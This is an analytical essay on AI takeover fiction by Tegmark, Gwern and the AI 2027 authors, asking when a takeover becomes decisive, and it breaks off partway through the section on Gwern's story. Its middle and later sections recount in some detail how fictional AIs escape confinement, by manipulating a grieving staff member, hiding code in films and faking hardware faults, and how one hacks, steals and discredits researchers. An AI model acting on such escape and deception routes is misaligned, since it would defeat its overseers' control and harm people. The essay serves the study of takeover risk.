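# Takeover Fiction Written by AI Forecasters and Researchers, 2017 to 2025

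## What are these stories, and how can a plot turn on one moment?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an AI system, or a group of people using one, gains control of the world in a way that others cannot reverse. Researchers have mostly argued about the possibility in essays and papers, but between 2017 and 2025 several people who study AI or forecast its progress wrote stories about a takeover, with dates, characters and a chain of events. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists takeover by an AI and takeover by whoever controls one as separate dangers. Three stories, from 2017, 2022 and 2025, together cover both.

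### The three works

The oldest of these stories opens *Life 3.0* (2017), a book about the future of AI by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is about 7,000 words long, and the magazine Nautilus published a version titled *The Last Invention of Man*. Tegmark uses the story as a thought experiment and returns to it in later chapters with variations. In it, the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company, builds Prometheus, an AI that excels at programming AI systems, and has it redesign itself. The team keeps Prometheus confined offline and uses what it produces to gain money, then political influence, and finally control of the world.

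In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who follows machine learning closely, tells a much faster story in about 8,000 words. His stated aim is to help readers imagine a sudden takeover that uses only effects already known from neural networks, and to make the machine learning of 2022 look strange again. A researcher at an invented company starts a routine experiment and goes out to the bars. Overnight, the resulting model comes to suspect that it is "Clippy", the villain of an old web page about dangerous AI, and copies itself to an outside computer. It then steals money, buys computing power and takes over the world.

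*AI 2027* appeared online in April 2025. Its authors are former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' text to make it livelier. At roughly 15,000 words, it is about twice as long as either of the other two, not counting its research supplements. The authors say they aim to predict accurately and are not recommending anything. They also wrote it because, according to *AI 2027*, very few people had tried to set out any plausible path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. The year in the title was their single most likely date for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.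 In the plot, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, hands more and more of its research to its own AIs, whose goals turn out to differ from the company's, while a Chinese rival follows close behind. A committee then votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings, one in which the AIs take over and another in which a small group of people keeps control.

### Takeoff, explosion, misalignment

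In all three plots, an AI must go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers on AI call this transition takeoff, and its speed determines how long people have to react. An online explainer, *Superintelligence FAQ*, gives an example of a moderate takeoff in which AIs are less intelligent than a smart adult late in 2065 and far smarter than Einstein in 2066. A fast takeoff might take days or weeks. Writers define these speeds differently. Below, "fast" means days to months and "slow" means years.

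People who expect a fast takeoff usually do so because of the intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that results when AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided, Good added, that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good still claimed, at the start of the paper's abstract, that human survival depends on building the machine early. Vernor Vinge's *Technological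 Singularity* quotes Good's argument, along with his forecast that the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. Tegmark's fictional team follows this argument, so Prometheus learns to program AI systems before it learns much else.

Good's reasoning implies that machines would keep improving, but it doesn't establish how fast. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and even a very capable machine has to wait for experiments to finish. *AI 2027* quantifies the pace with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which measures how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. At 100, a training cost that used to halve every year would halve every 3.65 days, but not for long. If ordinary research would have hit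 diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, research at 100 times the speed would hit them after 18 to 37 days. On these assumptions, an intelligence explosion would be fast and short, and a plot depends on how much an AI can do at the level where it stops.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could pull ahead. Miles Brundage quotes his objection in a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Hanson argues that intelligence is only a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for a single project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. *AI 2027* partly accommodates his objection, because OpenBrain's competitors trail it by only three to nine months.

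Besides speed, a plot needs misalignment to produce a hostile AI, meaning an AI whose goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Developers train a modern AI's neural network on examples and rewards instead of writing its behaviour line by line. A company can write down the principles it wants the network to hold, but *AI 2027* points out that it has no way to check whether the training instilled them. A misaligned AI may still understand what its developers wanted. The AI in Gwern's story knows that its makers did not intend the reward it is after, and does not care. A misaligned goal could lead to world conquest because, Bostrom argues, almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps the goal unchanged and acquires resources, and people who might switch it off are then in the way.

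### Four meanings of "the decisive moment"

The question of when the AI takes over in one of these stories has at least four answers, which can be years apart in a single plot.

The *capability jump* is the point at which an AI becomes able to do what the takeover requires. How capable the AI must be depends on the plan. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, distinguishes full superintelligence from a few crucial capabilities, which might be enough for an AI that is otherwise quite ordinary.

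A *deciding choice* sends the plot to one ending rather than another. The committee vote in *AI 2027* is the obvious candidate among the three works, but an AI can also make such a choice. Soon after it escapes, the AI in Gwern's story has to decide whether to lie low for years or act immediately.

The *point of no return* is the time after which people can no longer prevent the outcome, whether or not they notice. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, written five years before the scenario that made him widely known, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that anyone planning a career or a research programme should care about the day they can no longer reduce the risk much. That day might come years before an AI holds political power or the world economy visibly speeds up. He considered only points of no return caused by AI, since a nuclear war or a pandemic could also end people's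 chances of influencing the outcome. He allowed that people might lose their influence gradually, over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. The point of no return in a plot can therefore be a stretch of time, and often the text doesn't give enough detail to date it more precisely.

The *open strike* comes last. It is the moment when the takeover becomes visible, usually through force. Sotala notes that most discussions assume an AI will turn on people once it can obtain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. But an AI might strike later or earlier than that. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a machine that does not age can be patient, and that a restrained, covert approach may serve it better than a sudden attack. An AI that expects its developers to shut it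 down or replace it might instead strike long before it could be sure of winning.

Kokotajlo's own examples show that these events need not happen together. In one, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and there is no time to persuade other developers of the danger before they build their own. The capability jump and the point of no return have both passed, though conquest may be years away. In another, many limited AIs earn so much money throughout the economy that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. Here people can lose their chance without a jump or a strike. In the third, an AI that is good at little except persuasion damages public debate so badly that no government or company will take the risk seriously. The point of no return then comes before any AI can take over anything.

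### The removal test and its weakness

The French critic Roland Barthes, in a 1966 essay on the structure of narrative, drew a distinction that helps identify which of these events the ending depends on. Some events, which he called nuclei, open or close an alternative that matters for what follows, as when a telephone rings and the hero may answer it or not. Others, which he called catalysers, fill the space in between, as when the hero crosses the room and puts down a cigarette on the way to the phone. Removing a catalyser changes only how the story is told, while removing a nucleus changes the story itself. Barthes also observed that readers of a narrative are tempted to take whatever comes later as the effect of whatever came before, which is a good reason to doubt that a vivid scene just before a catastrophe caused it.

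The removal test carries this over from the telling to the world that the story describes. Take an event out, leave everything else as the author set it up, and ask whether the ending would still follow. Suppose a plot contains ten events that might matter. If the ending fails without one of them and survives the loss of any of the other nine, the plot has a single decisive moment. If six of the ten are each indispensable, the plot is a chain, and that is close to the opposite case, since a stroke of luck at any of six places would have saved everyone. And if the ending survives every removal, then either broader conditions are producing it or somebody stands ready to supply whatever goes missing. (Only events inside the plot count. Without the invention of the computer no AI story reaches its ending, and nobody learns anything from that.)

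A count of effective actors accompanies the test. These are the people, groups or AIs in the story whose choice could change the ending. Their number can be far smaller than the cast. A million copies of one AI that share a goal and choose alike count as one actor. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation but has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it. The managers still sign every decision, but none of them is an effective actor. The count can also be high at a single decisive moment, as when a committee is split and any of several members could swing the vote.

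The removal test has a serious weakness for stories about races. An event may be removable only because a rival would have done the same thing. The recruits in Tegmark's tale join the project because they are convinced that if they don't do it first, someone less idealistic will. OpenBrain has competitors a few months behind, so if its breakthrough is removed, another company may make a similar one. The test would then seem to show that the breakthrough made no difference, which can't be right, because some breakthrough of that kind had to happen. Philosophers of causation call this problem preemption. If an assassin shoots the king while a second assassin waits with a loaded gun, the first shot killed the king even though he would have died anyway.

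A reader can better judge whether an ending depends on one event by imagining the story without it twice, first removing the event alone and then removing it together with its likely substitutes. If the ending survives the first removal but not the second, it depends on a kind of event that several actors could bring about, and stopping any one of them would achieve little. The answer also depends on how exactly the ending is defined. Without the Omega Team, another company might still have come to rule the world, but it would have been a different ruler and, if the team is right about its rivals, a worse one. The method still involves guesswork, because authors rarely describe what would have happened otherwise. *AI 2027* is unusual in having two branches that start from roughly the same premises, so for at least one event the reader can compare the outcome with a written alternative.

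None of the three works sorts its own events this way. The four meanings, the removal test and the count of actors were devised to compare these plots and should not be taken as a theory of how a real takeover would happen. The most similar work in the research literature is a taxonomy by Clarke and Martin (2021). *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* separates seven prominent scenarios by three variables: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one AI system takes over or many do, and what goals the systems pursue. For goals, it distinguishes outer misalignment, where developers reward the wrong thing, from inner misalignment, where a system picks up some other goal during training. It also lists further variables, including competitive pressure and the "irreversibility mechanism", meaning when and how a takeover becomes irreversible.

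The two schemes have much in common. Speed bears on the capability jump, irreversibility is another name for the point of no return, and competitive pressure covers the rival who would have done the same. They differ in how they treat people. Clarke and Martin count the AI systems that take over, whereas effective actors include humans, so a plot with one AI and a divided committee has one AI system but several effective actors. Clarke and Martin have no variable for a deciding choice and didn't need one, since they were comparing kinds of scenario, not asking who could have acted differently on a given day. Their definition of takeover also requires AI systems with undesirable goals to be making the most consequential decisions. Tegmark's tale of the Omega Team would not qualify, because its AI does what the team tells it to do.

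Clarke and Martin also give a reason not to treat the sudden, single-AI plot as the standard one. They report a survey that asked AI safety and governance researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average, respondents gave 16% to a classic superintelligence, 34% to two scenarios in which many AIs gain influence more slowly, 26% to war and misuse, and the rest to other causes. Three years earlier, Sotala had complained in *Some conceptual highlights* that writers who focus on one scenario are more likely to miss the alternatives. They also give critics an easy target, he argued, because a very specific story contains many details that could each turn out false.

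### A trial run on Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom describes a takeover with no characters and hardly any setting, which makes the events easy to separate. The sequence has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence but relies on human programmers for most of the work. The recursive self-improvement phase starts when the AI becomes better at AI design than the programmers, and an intelligence explosion follows. In the covert preparation phase, the AI works out a plan, conceals its abilities, perhaps pretends to be docile, and escapes any confinement by persuading its keepers or by hacking. The overt implementation phase begins once the AI no longer needs secrecy.

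The capability jump occurs in the self-improvement phase, and the open strike, if there is one, comes at the start of overt implementation. Bostrom does not date the point of no return, but Clarke and Martin, in their account of the classic single-AI scenario, place it after the intelligence explosion. One could argue for a somewhat later date, while the AI is still confined to a machine that somebody might unplug, though Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be good at dealing with such a person. A deciding choice is hardest to find. The last choice that people clearly have comes before the explosion, when they decide whether to build the seed AI and with what safeguards.

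The decisive moment in Bostrom's sequence is the capability jump, when the AI outdoes its programmers. Without it, the AI goes on depending on them and the later phases never start, though Bostrom mentions that an AI gifted at strategy could reach the same jump by manoeuvring humans into improving it. The number of effective actors also falls at this point, from the project and anyone able to restrain it to the AI alone. The other events can be replaced or left out. If the gatekeeper refuses to be persuaded, the AI can hack its way out. Bostrom retells a scenario of Eliezer Yudkowsky's in which an AI designs proteins, orders the DNA by mail, and finds one gullible person to mix the vials, which starts it on the way to molecular manufacturing. He warns against fixating on such details and expects a superintelligence to find a better plan than any human could, so the ending doesn't depend on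 the laboratory or the dupe. Even the strike is unnecessary, since an AI sure of its own invincibility might not target people at all, and simply cover the Earth with solar panels and reactors until humanity dies from the loss of its habitat.

This result depends a good deal on Bostrom's assumption that the superintelligence wants to seize power and has no peers yet. If a second project is a few months behind the first, another crossover would follow within the year even if the first were removed. The ending then depends on a crossover happening somewhere, while the importance of any particular one depends on how far ahead the leader is. Hanson goes further, objecting that if no project can outpace the rest of the world by much, abilities rise across many systems at once, and the number of effective actors may never fall to one.

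## Does the Omega Team's takeover happen at the launch or over the years after it?

The Omega Team's story covers many years, but its first weekend is told almost hour by hour. Tegmark (2017) sets the launch at 9 a.m. on a Friday, when the team members' families think they have left for a company retreat. Prometheus is at first slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems, but it is fast enough to do the equivalent of thousands of person-years of work. It finishes version 2.0, still below human level, by 10 a.m. Version 5.0 starts at 2 p.m. and far exceeds the team's performance benchmarks. By nightfall the team has version 10.0 and puts it to work earning money.

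The team first earns money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, a website that pays people to do small chores such as transcribing audio. Prometheus can do about half the types of chore acceptably. For each type it designs a small program that does only that chore, and the team runs these programs on rented Amazon computers under the names of thousands of invented people. Every dollar spent on computing brings back more than two. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the team's money doubles every eight hours. Tegmark also gives the return as 9% an hour and as eightfold growth a day. These figures agree, since a dollar growing at 9% an hour becomes $1.99 after eight hours and $7.91 after 24. He doesn't give the starting sum, but six doublings fit between Friday evening and Sunday evening, so about $16,000 would have grown to a million dollars in that time.

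Growth like that can't last, because nine more days of it would have turned a million dollars into $134 trillion, well above the world's yearly output in 2017. The team soon finds that it can't earn more than about $1 million a day on MTurk without attracting attention. Its next business, a website selling animated series, opens the following Friday and takes in $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three. Daily income has then risen a hundredfold in a little over three months, doubling about every two weeks. That is some 40 times slower than on the first weekend, because growth now depends on how quickly people subscribe.

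Later stages are slower still. Prometheus can design better computer hardware, but the team has to hire scientists and engineers to build it, and feeds them research reports that supposedly come from colleagues at other sites. This work takes up to two years, limited by how fast people can learn. Meanwhile, companies that the team secretly owns bring out new batteries, solar panels, cancer drugs and robots. Within a year of the launch, the team adds news channels, which carry no advertisements and lose money on purpose. The channels spend about another year winning trust before they start trying to change people's views. They promote seven slogans meant to weaken every existing centre of power: democracy, tax cuts, cuts in government social services, cuts in military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Parties with this programme win landslides in one nation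 after another, with candidates Prometheus has picked. Finally, the Humanitarian Alliance, a charity set up by the team's companies, takes over the work of governments until its budget is far larger than all of theirs combined. Tegmark doesn't date this last stage, but he mentions later in the book that the takeover took many years.

### One day of progress and years of politics

The capability jump comes at the beginning, though it isn't complete on the Friday. On Sunday morning Prometheus is still bad at making films, but after watching a few hundred, it makes one that moves the team to tears that night. During its first week it gives the team a step-by-step plan for building a business empire. So it takes about a day to become far better than people at programming AI, and perhaps a week to be able to plan a takeover.

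The Omega Team never attacks openly, though coups and mass uprisings near the end topple a few dictators who have refused to be bought. By then the Alliance is already acting as a world government, and most people are grateful to it.

The jump is the step that matters most under the removal test. Without it, the team has a program slightly worse than its own staff, and the rest of the story can't follow. If the launch had merely failed that Friday, the team would presumably have tried again, so the ending depends on the team getting self-improvement to work before anyone else, and hardly on the date. The later steps are easier to replace. Without the MTurk money, the team could presumably have got funds from the company's chief financial officer, though asking would have been awkward. The team also considers playing the stock market but drops the idea because selling its own products will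 pay better. The news channels and elections matter more, but only because the team wants people's consent. Tegmark points out in chapter 4 of *Life 3.0* (2017) that a less scrupulous CEO could have used Prometheus to design a slow-acting disease and offered the antidote only to people who agreed to wear a tracking bracelet.

On this reading, the takeover happens at the launch and the later years only carry it out. But the removal test only takes events away, so it misses the threat of a leak, which never happens in the plot. The Omegas have to keep their secret for years while hiring screenwriters, spokespeople, engineers and data-centre staff who mustn't learn what Prometheus is. The CEO warns the team at the start that powerful governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut the project down or steal its code. One leak in the first year might have been enough to stop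 them. The years after the launch therefore matter because somebody could have stopped the plan during them, even though no single event in them is indispensable to it.

Tegmark never says when that period ends, but the point of no return probably comes around the end of the second year. By then the team has computing centres around the world under the names of apparently unconnected companies, and it makes better computers than anybody else and keeps them for Prometheus. In many countries it also runs the most trusted news channels, so a government that raided the headquarters would have to justify the raid to an audience that got its news from the team. The launch seems too early, because the main Prometheus engine then sits in one room, and a government that knew about it could have seized it. The latest plausible date is when the Alliance outspends all governments together. All this is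 inference from a few details, and another reader could reasonably choose a date a year earlier or later. It also applies only to outsiders, since the Omegas keep Prometheus confined until the last page of the prelude and could apparently call off the plan at any time.

### A large cast and very few actors

Many people in the story have reasons to resist. Rival news executives can't make a profit against free channels with more money, so they sell out to consortia that later turn out to belong to the Omegas. Investment firms' trading algorithms stop working. Old industries all ask for bailouts at once and fight each other for limited public funds. Conservative parties find that somebody has taken their slogans, and that the tax cuts mostly help their supporters' high-tech competitors. The left opposes the cuts in social services but can't deny that services have improved since companies began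 to provide them. Tegmark comments that the resistance was so ineffective that it was almost as if the resisters had walked into a trap.

Voters are a harder case, because the elections do take place and people have good reasons to vote as they do. Most tell pollsters that their lives are getting better. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4% of the world's income, so doubling their income would cost roughly another 4% of the world's income, which the team's companies can afford. Voters could still refuse, but they would have to do so in many countries at once, against candidates chosen for their appeal, while getting much of their news from the winning side. Refusal in one country might delay the takeover but wouldn't prevent it.

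Outsiders come closest to affecting the outcome when the media company takes off and some of them speculate that its owners have a powerful AI. The team responds with a disinformation campaign that costs a small part of its revenue. It opens a Manhattan office full of spokespeople, hires real screenwriters as cover, and claims to buy its films from studios in places such as Yakutsk, where few reporters will go to check. Tegmark calls the campaign fairly successful and moves on to the data centres. The plot is weak here, because a stubborn journalist or an intelligence agency could have changed the ending at this stage, a few months in, and the plan works only because none of them tries hard enough.

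As written, the prelude has close to one effective actor, because the team acts together under its CEO and no rival team has anything like Prometheus. Prometheus would count as a second actor if it could refuse, but in the prelude it answers every question and does nothing else.

### The security specialist's objection

Only one disagreement inside the team changes the plan. After making money on MTurk, most of the Omegas want to sell computer games. They expect Prometheus to make a highly addictive game in 24 hours with $1 million of computing. If the game brought in $250 million in a week, their money would have doubled eight times in eight days. With more games, they could reach $10 billion before long. A cybersecurity specialist talks them out of it because she thinks Prometheus might use the games to escape.

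Her argument depends on how the team confines Prometheus. The main engine has no internet connection. It learns from a stored copy of much of the web, and can only send messages and documents to a single computer that the team controls. The small programs for MTurk have to run on outside machines, so the team puts each one inside a simulated computer, nicknamed Pandora's Box, with no keyboard, screen or network. For transcription, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. The team then erases the box's memory and reinstalls the program, so that it can't carry what it learns from one job to the next. A computer game can't run in such a box because it needs full use of the player's machine. The team also can't fully understand the code that Prometheus writes, and would have no way of knowing whether a game was spreading copies of itself online. A curious customer might also take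 the game apart, find the box and start asking questions.

The specialist's objection rules out selling games or any other software, a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The team turns to films because people can watch a film and understand what it is. Fear of an escape also stops the team from building robotic factories that Prometheus could run, so the team has to teach human engineers instead. Much of the story's length comes from these precautions. Tegmark writes in chapter 4 that the Omegas slowed Prometheus to a crawl by insisting on staying in control.

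Her objection is the choice after the launch that most likely decided the outcome. If the team had ignored her, Prometheus might have ended up in charge instead of the Omegas. But this is true only if the precautions she defends would have worked, and Tegmark doubts that they would.

### Chapter 4 lets Prometheus out

In chapter 4, Tegmark revisits the prelude and offers several variations on it. In one, the CEO has the aims of a Hitler or a Stalin, either from the start or once he has power. Prometheus monitors every message and call, and operates a security bracelet that everyone must wear and that injects poison if the wearer tries to remove it. All this could begin the day after the prelude ends, without changing anything in it. In another version, armed federal agents, or foreign agents disguised as them, raid the headquarters, arrest the team and take Prometheus for their government.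 Tegmark admits that even in 2017 a project this large would have had trouble staying hidden from state surveillance. Governments therefore regain influence over who rules with Prometheus's help, but in this version someone still rules with it.

In the longest alternative scenario, Prometheus escapes from the Omegas. Tegmark argues that it would probably try to get out even if they had given it the goal of helping humanity flourish. He compares Prometheus to the only survivor over the age of five, and the Omegas to kindergartners who have locked that adult in a cell. The children want help but veto anything that looks like a way out. An adult who cared about them would still try to leave, because the children would be better off with the adult free.

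He then describes how Prometheus might escape. Steve, a junior Omega whose wife recently died in a traffic accident, works night shifts. Prometheus identifies him from his typing rhythm and spelling mistakes, and one night it shows him a simulation of her. The next night, at the simulation's request, he connects her old laptop to the terminal. The laptop has had no security updates since her death, so Prometheus breaks into it within seconds and hides software on it. When Steve takes the laptop home, the software spreads through a neighbour's wireless network to computers around the world. From one of these, it attacks the computer that guards Prometheus, which is vulnerable from the outside, and opens a connection to the internet.

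The scene with Steve is the most dramatic in the chapter, but Tegmark goes on to show that Prometheus could have escaped without him. If the team had required two people at the terminal and allowed only typed text, Prometheus could have hidden a program in a film file and used a flaw in somebody's video player to run it. It could have faked a hardware fault so that the team took out a drive for testing. Or it could have put a puzzle in a film's closing credits for a viewer named Fred, who would have assembled the hidden program and received over $10,000 in bitcoin. If Fred had missed the first clue, Prometheus could have released more obvious ones until someone noticed.

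After Prometheus escapes, events follow the Omegas' plan but much faster. Prometheus begins with no money or helpers, earns its first million on MTurk in a day, and then sells the computer games that the specialist had vetoed, making $250 million in the first week. The escape scenario also shows more clearly than the prelude when the takeover becomes irreversible. Tegmark writes that once Prometheus has nuclear-powered robot factories hidden in uranium mines, even the firmest sceptics would have agreed that nobody could stop it, had they known. The last sceptics give in only when robots start settling the Solar System. The point of no return therefore comes no later than the factories, and probably earlier, and hardly anybody notices it.

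The escape isn't a second decisive moment if the question is whether a single power comes to rule the world, because that happens either way and the escape only speeds it up. If the question is who rules, the failure of the confinement matters a great deal, but no particular failure does. Without Steve, Prometheus still had Fred and the faulty hard drive as ways out. Only a confinement that held against every attempt for years would have kept the Omegas in charge, and Tegmark considers an escape highly likely. In his view, the important decision was made on Friday morning or earlier, when the team set Prometheus to improve itself without knowing how its goals would change. A reader with more faith in computer security might give the specialist's objection more weight. Tegmark supports his estimate with flaws he wrote into the Omegas' precautions himself, and with the hard-to-test argument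 that a superintelligence would find others that people can't imagine.

### Without a monopoly there is no Friday

Tegmark observes that all these versions have a takeoff that lasts days and a single winner, and that the fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely. If progress had taken decades, other companies would have had time to catch up. Competition would then have driven the price of MTurk chores to almost nothing, and the Omegas would never have made the profits that paid for everything else. They doubled their money every eight hours only because nobody else could do the same work as cheaply.

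The speed of the launch depends on assumptions too. The Omegas had made up for poor software with an enormous amount of hardware, so Prometheus could improve many times over just by rewriting its code. It also had a copy of much of the web to learn from once it was clever enough. Tegmark considers what would happen if the first human-level AI cost $1 million for each hour of human-level work. It would be cheaper to keep paying programmers, so self-improvement would have to wait while people brought the cost down to $100,000 an hour, then $10,000, and eventually below a programmer's wage. An intelligence explosion could still follow, but the million-dollar version would already have made headlines, giving governments and competitors a long warning. The decisive moment in the prelude would instead have been spread over years and involved many actors.

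Tegmark tells the fast versions as stories, with several pages of scenes about Steve and Fred, but he discusses slow takeoff through arguments about game theory and how technology changes the size of organisations. Readers are likely to remember the fast versions better for that reason alone, although he takes no position on whether a fast or slow takeoff is more probable.

### Objections and the author's purpose

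The book sold well, and its reviews were mostly positive. In Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* (2017), the journalist Dan Falk reported favourable reviews in *Science*, *Nature* and several newspapers, and found the book more grounded than Tegmark's earlier one on multiple universes. Falk didn't discuss the Omega Team, but two less favourable reviewers did.

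Leonardo Impett, writing in New Left Review, called the prelude an "Asimov-esque tale". He criticised the book as a whole for ignoring the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence and saying little about AI's role in global capitalism. He also noted that many researchers would doubt whether a machine without a body could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter, as Prometheus does. That doubt is less convincing now that language models have learned so much from text. His point about engineering is stronger, because the prelude begins with the hard part nearly finished and never explains how the Omegas did it. The plot is full of markets, shell companies and underpaid online work, but they mostly serve as tools for the team, and no tax office or competition authority ever investigates its business empire, the largest in history.

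In *Tegmark's Book of Foom* (2017), Robin Hanson applies to the prelude his doubts, discussed earlier in connection with Bostrom, about one project outrunning the world. He finds it odd that a small team "somehow" knows how to start the process while no other team on Earth is remotely close. Hanson infers that Tegmark believes in some simple general method that makes a computer better at everything before it is good at anything in particular. People don't learn that way. Students mostly pick up specific skills and struggle to apply them even to a slightly different exam question. The nearest historical parallel Hanson can think of is the human ability to talk, reason and copy one another, which took about a million years to give our species control of the planet. He grants that a team with a fast enough method could stay ahead, but replies that this "says little about how likely is that premise".

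In Hanson's summary, Prometheus takes over the news media, education and then the world within a few months, but in Tegmark's story this takes years. The mistake doesn't weaken Hanson's main objection, which is about the first day. It may even show how strongly that day affects a reader's memory of what follows.

Tegmark has in effect replied that he wasn't estimating a probability. In Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, a podcast interview, he said he wrote the story because people are fixated on robots, and he wanted them to see that intelligence is what matters. Prometheus has no body, and for most of the prelude it only produces documents, films and advice. In Davey's *Transcript* (2017), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, he said the book describes a controversy and doesn't tell people what to think. In Chapter 4 he advises readers to take the scenarios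 with a grain of salt. He thinks the rapid ones are worth exploring in detail because nobody can show that they are extremely unlikely, even if a slower one is more probable.

This answers part of the criticism. The prelude shows quite well that intelligence would be enough to gain power, and it can do so without showing that anyone will suddenly acquire that much intelligence. But Hanson is still right to ask for more argument, because Tegmark also uses the possibility of a sudden takeoff to argue that researchers must solve hard problems about an AI's goals before anyone builds a superintelligence. How urgent that work is depends partly on how likely a sudden takeoff is.

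It didn't help that the story was separated from the related discussion in chapter 4. Tegmark told Ask A Biologist that it was the first thing he wrote for the book and that he meant it for that chapter, until his editor suggested opening with it. It now comes about a hundred pages before the grain-of-salt warning, the escape, the raid and the slower alternatives. Nautilus published the story without them, under the line "How AI might take over the world". The version there ended with a few questions for readers about whether anything like it could happen and whether they would want it to.

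## Is there one decisive moment in Gwern's story, or a chain of accidents?

Gwern starts with the making of the AI, a step that Tegmark skips. He kept to known kinds of neural network and known effects of scaling, which means making networks larger and training them with more data and computing power. Many of the technical phrases link to a paper or a news report, but the web page hides the links until the reader reaches the end. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, Gwern explained that he wanted people to dismiss the jargon as invented on a first reading, then go back and find that the papers were real. He suspected that few would go back.

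The story's headings mark the time since an experiment began, from one second to one century. The week section takes up well over half of the text and has a subheading for each day. The year, decade and century headings have no text under them, presumably because nobody is left alive by then.

### From a routine experiment to the end of the world

The researcher in Gwern's story works at a company called MoogleBook and has submitted a paper about HQU, a program that evolves learning algorithms. HQU generates many candidates, tests them on simulated games and other tasks, and gives more computing power to those that earn the most reward. A few earlier runs scored strangely well, so a reviewer has asked for more runs with different settings, such as larger batches of training data. The researcher thinks the worry is silly, but starts another run and leaves it going overnight.

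Within an hour, HQU makes a slightly better choice than usual, and the advantage compounds. The narrator lists half a dozen possible causes, including a clever design found by luck and a faulty chip, and doesn't choose between them. At 3 a.m. HQU "groks" a set of tasks. Researchers use this word when a network that has memorized its training examples suddenly learns the rule behind them. HQU now has a concept of itself as an agent in a world. It also notices that its reward comes from software much like other software it has learned to manipulate.

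HQU then reads the old web page about Clippy, an AI that behaves well at first and later turns on people to make paperclips. Clippy's situation resembles its own, so HQU puts the probability that it is Clippy at 0.001%. It also works out that Clippy would seize the computers that set its reward and get far more reward than HQU has ever received. Even a tiny chance of so much reward outweighs everything else, much as a tiny chance of eternal bliss does in Pascal's wager. HQU starts to favor actions Clippy would take, such as learning to hack, and treats this as further evidence that it is Clippy. The probability reaches 0.1% and keeps rising by one unit of log odds an hour. If the narrator means natural logarithms, HQU would need about seven more hours to reach even odds. It gets there sooner because it breaks into a badly written website and copies itself to the computer behind it, which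 a safe AI wouldn't have done.

On Friday the AI, which the narrator now calls Clippy, steals from a new cryptocurrency. Over the weekend it spends several hundred million dollars on rented computing power and invents faces for video calls with the sales staff. On Sunday it finds an unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system on many of the world's connected devices, and takes over about a billion machines. On Monday it begins to ruin the reputations of researchers who have noticed something odd. From Tuesday it uses most of the machines to train a much larger successor, Clippy2. Investigators take a copy apart on Wednesday and realise what they are facing. On Thursday the better-organised parts of the internet shut down, and Clippy2 comes online.

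Gwern describes the strike mostly by allusion. He mentions swarms of tiny machines that devour people, then lists many things people are not supposed to do, such as leaving nuclear arsenals open to cyberattack. He then explains, in a mock-philosophical paragraph, why Clippy2 only "fake-thinks", and ends it by noting that the deaths are real. Within a month Clippy launches the world's remaining missiles, apparently to reach the stars.

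The AI in this story becomes more capable in several steps. The jump at 3 a.m. gives HQU a motive and enough skill to escape, but the narrator later says that the first Clippy was good only for basic security research and finding obvious bugs. It is closer to Sotala's ordinary AI with a few crucial abilities than to a superintelligence. Clippy2 matches the best human minds at almost everything, but it arrives when the contest is nearly over. The point of no return is probably Sunday, when Clippy has so many copies that the narrator calls it "de facto immortal". Nobody understands the danger until three days later, and the open strike comes after that.

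### Taking the accidents away one at a time

The run stays below 50,000 petaflop-days, the size at which an international agreement called the Taipei Entente requires companies to report a run. A petaflop-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10^15 operations a second. A larger run needs a month's notice and an ethics board's approval, which would have made the researcher miss his deadline. If the limit had been lower, he wouldn't have started the run and this Clippy wouldn't have existed.

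Another run probably would have done the same, though. Some of the researcher's earlier runs had already scored strangely well. Colleagues in the company's European division had found that such jumps in performance could happen under many more conditions than researchers believed, but he hadn't heard about it. The compute limit dates from an earlier incident with a system called FluttershAI, which had needed more than 75,000 petaflop-days. He doesn't care whether a similar system would still need that much.

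The researcher being asleep matters less. The graphs of HQU's progress average over so many tasks that the jump at 3 a.m. appears as a small bump, so he would have seen nothing unusual. He does wake up that night, worried that he set up the run wrong, but falls asleep again. If he had got up and restarted it, he might have saved the world by accident, since a new run would have needed the same luck to make that jump.

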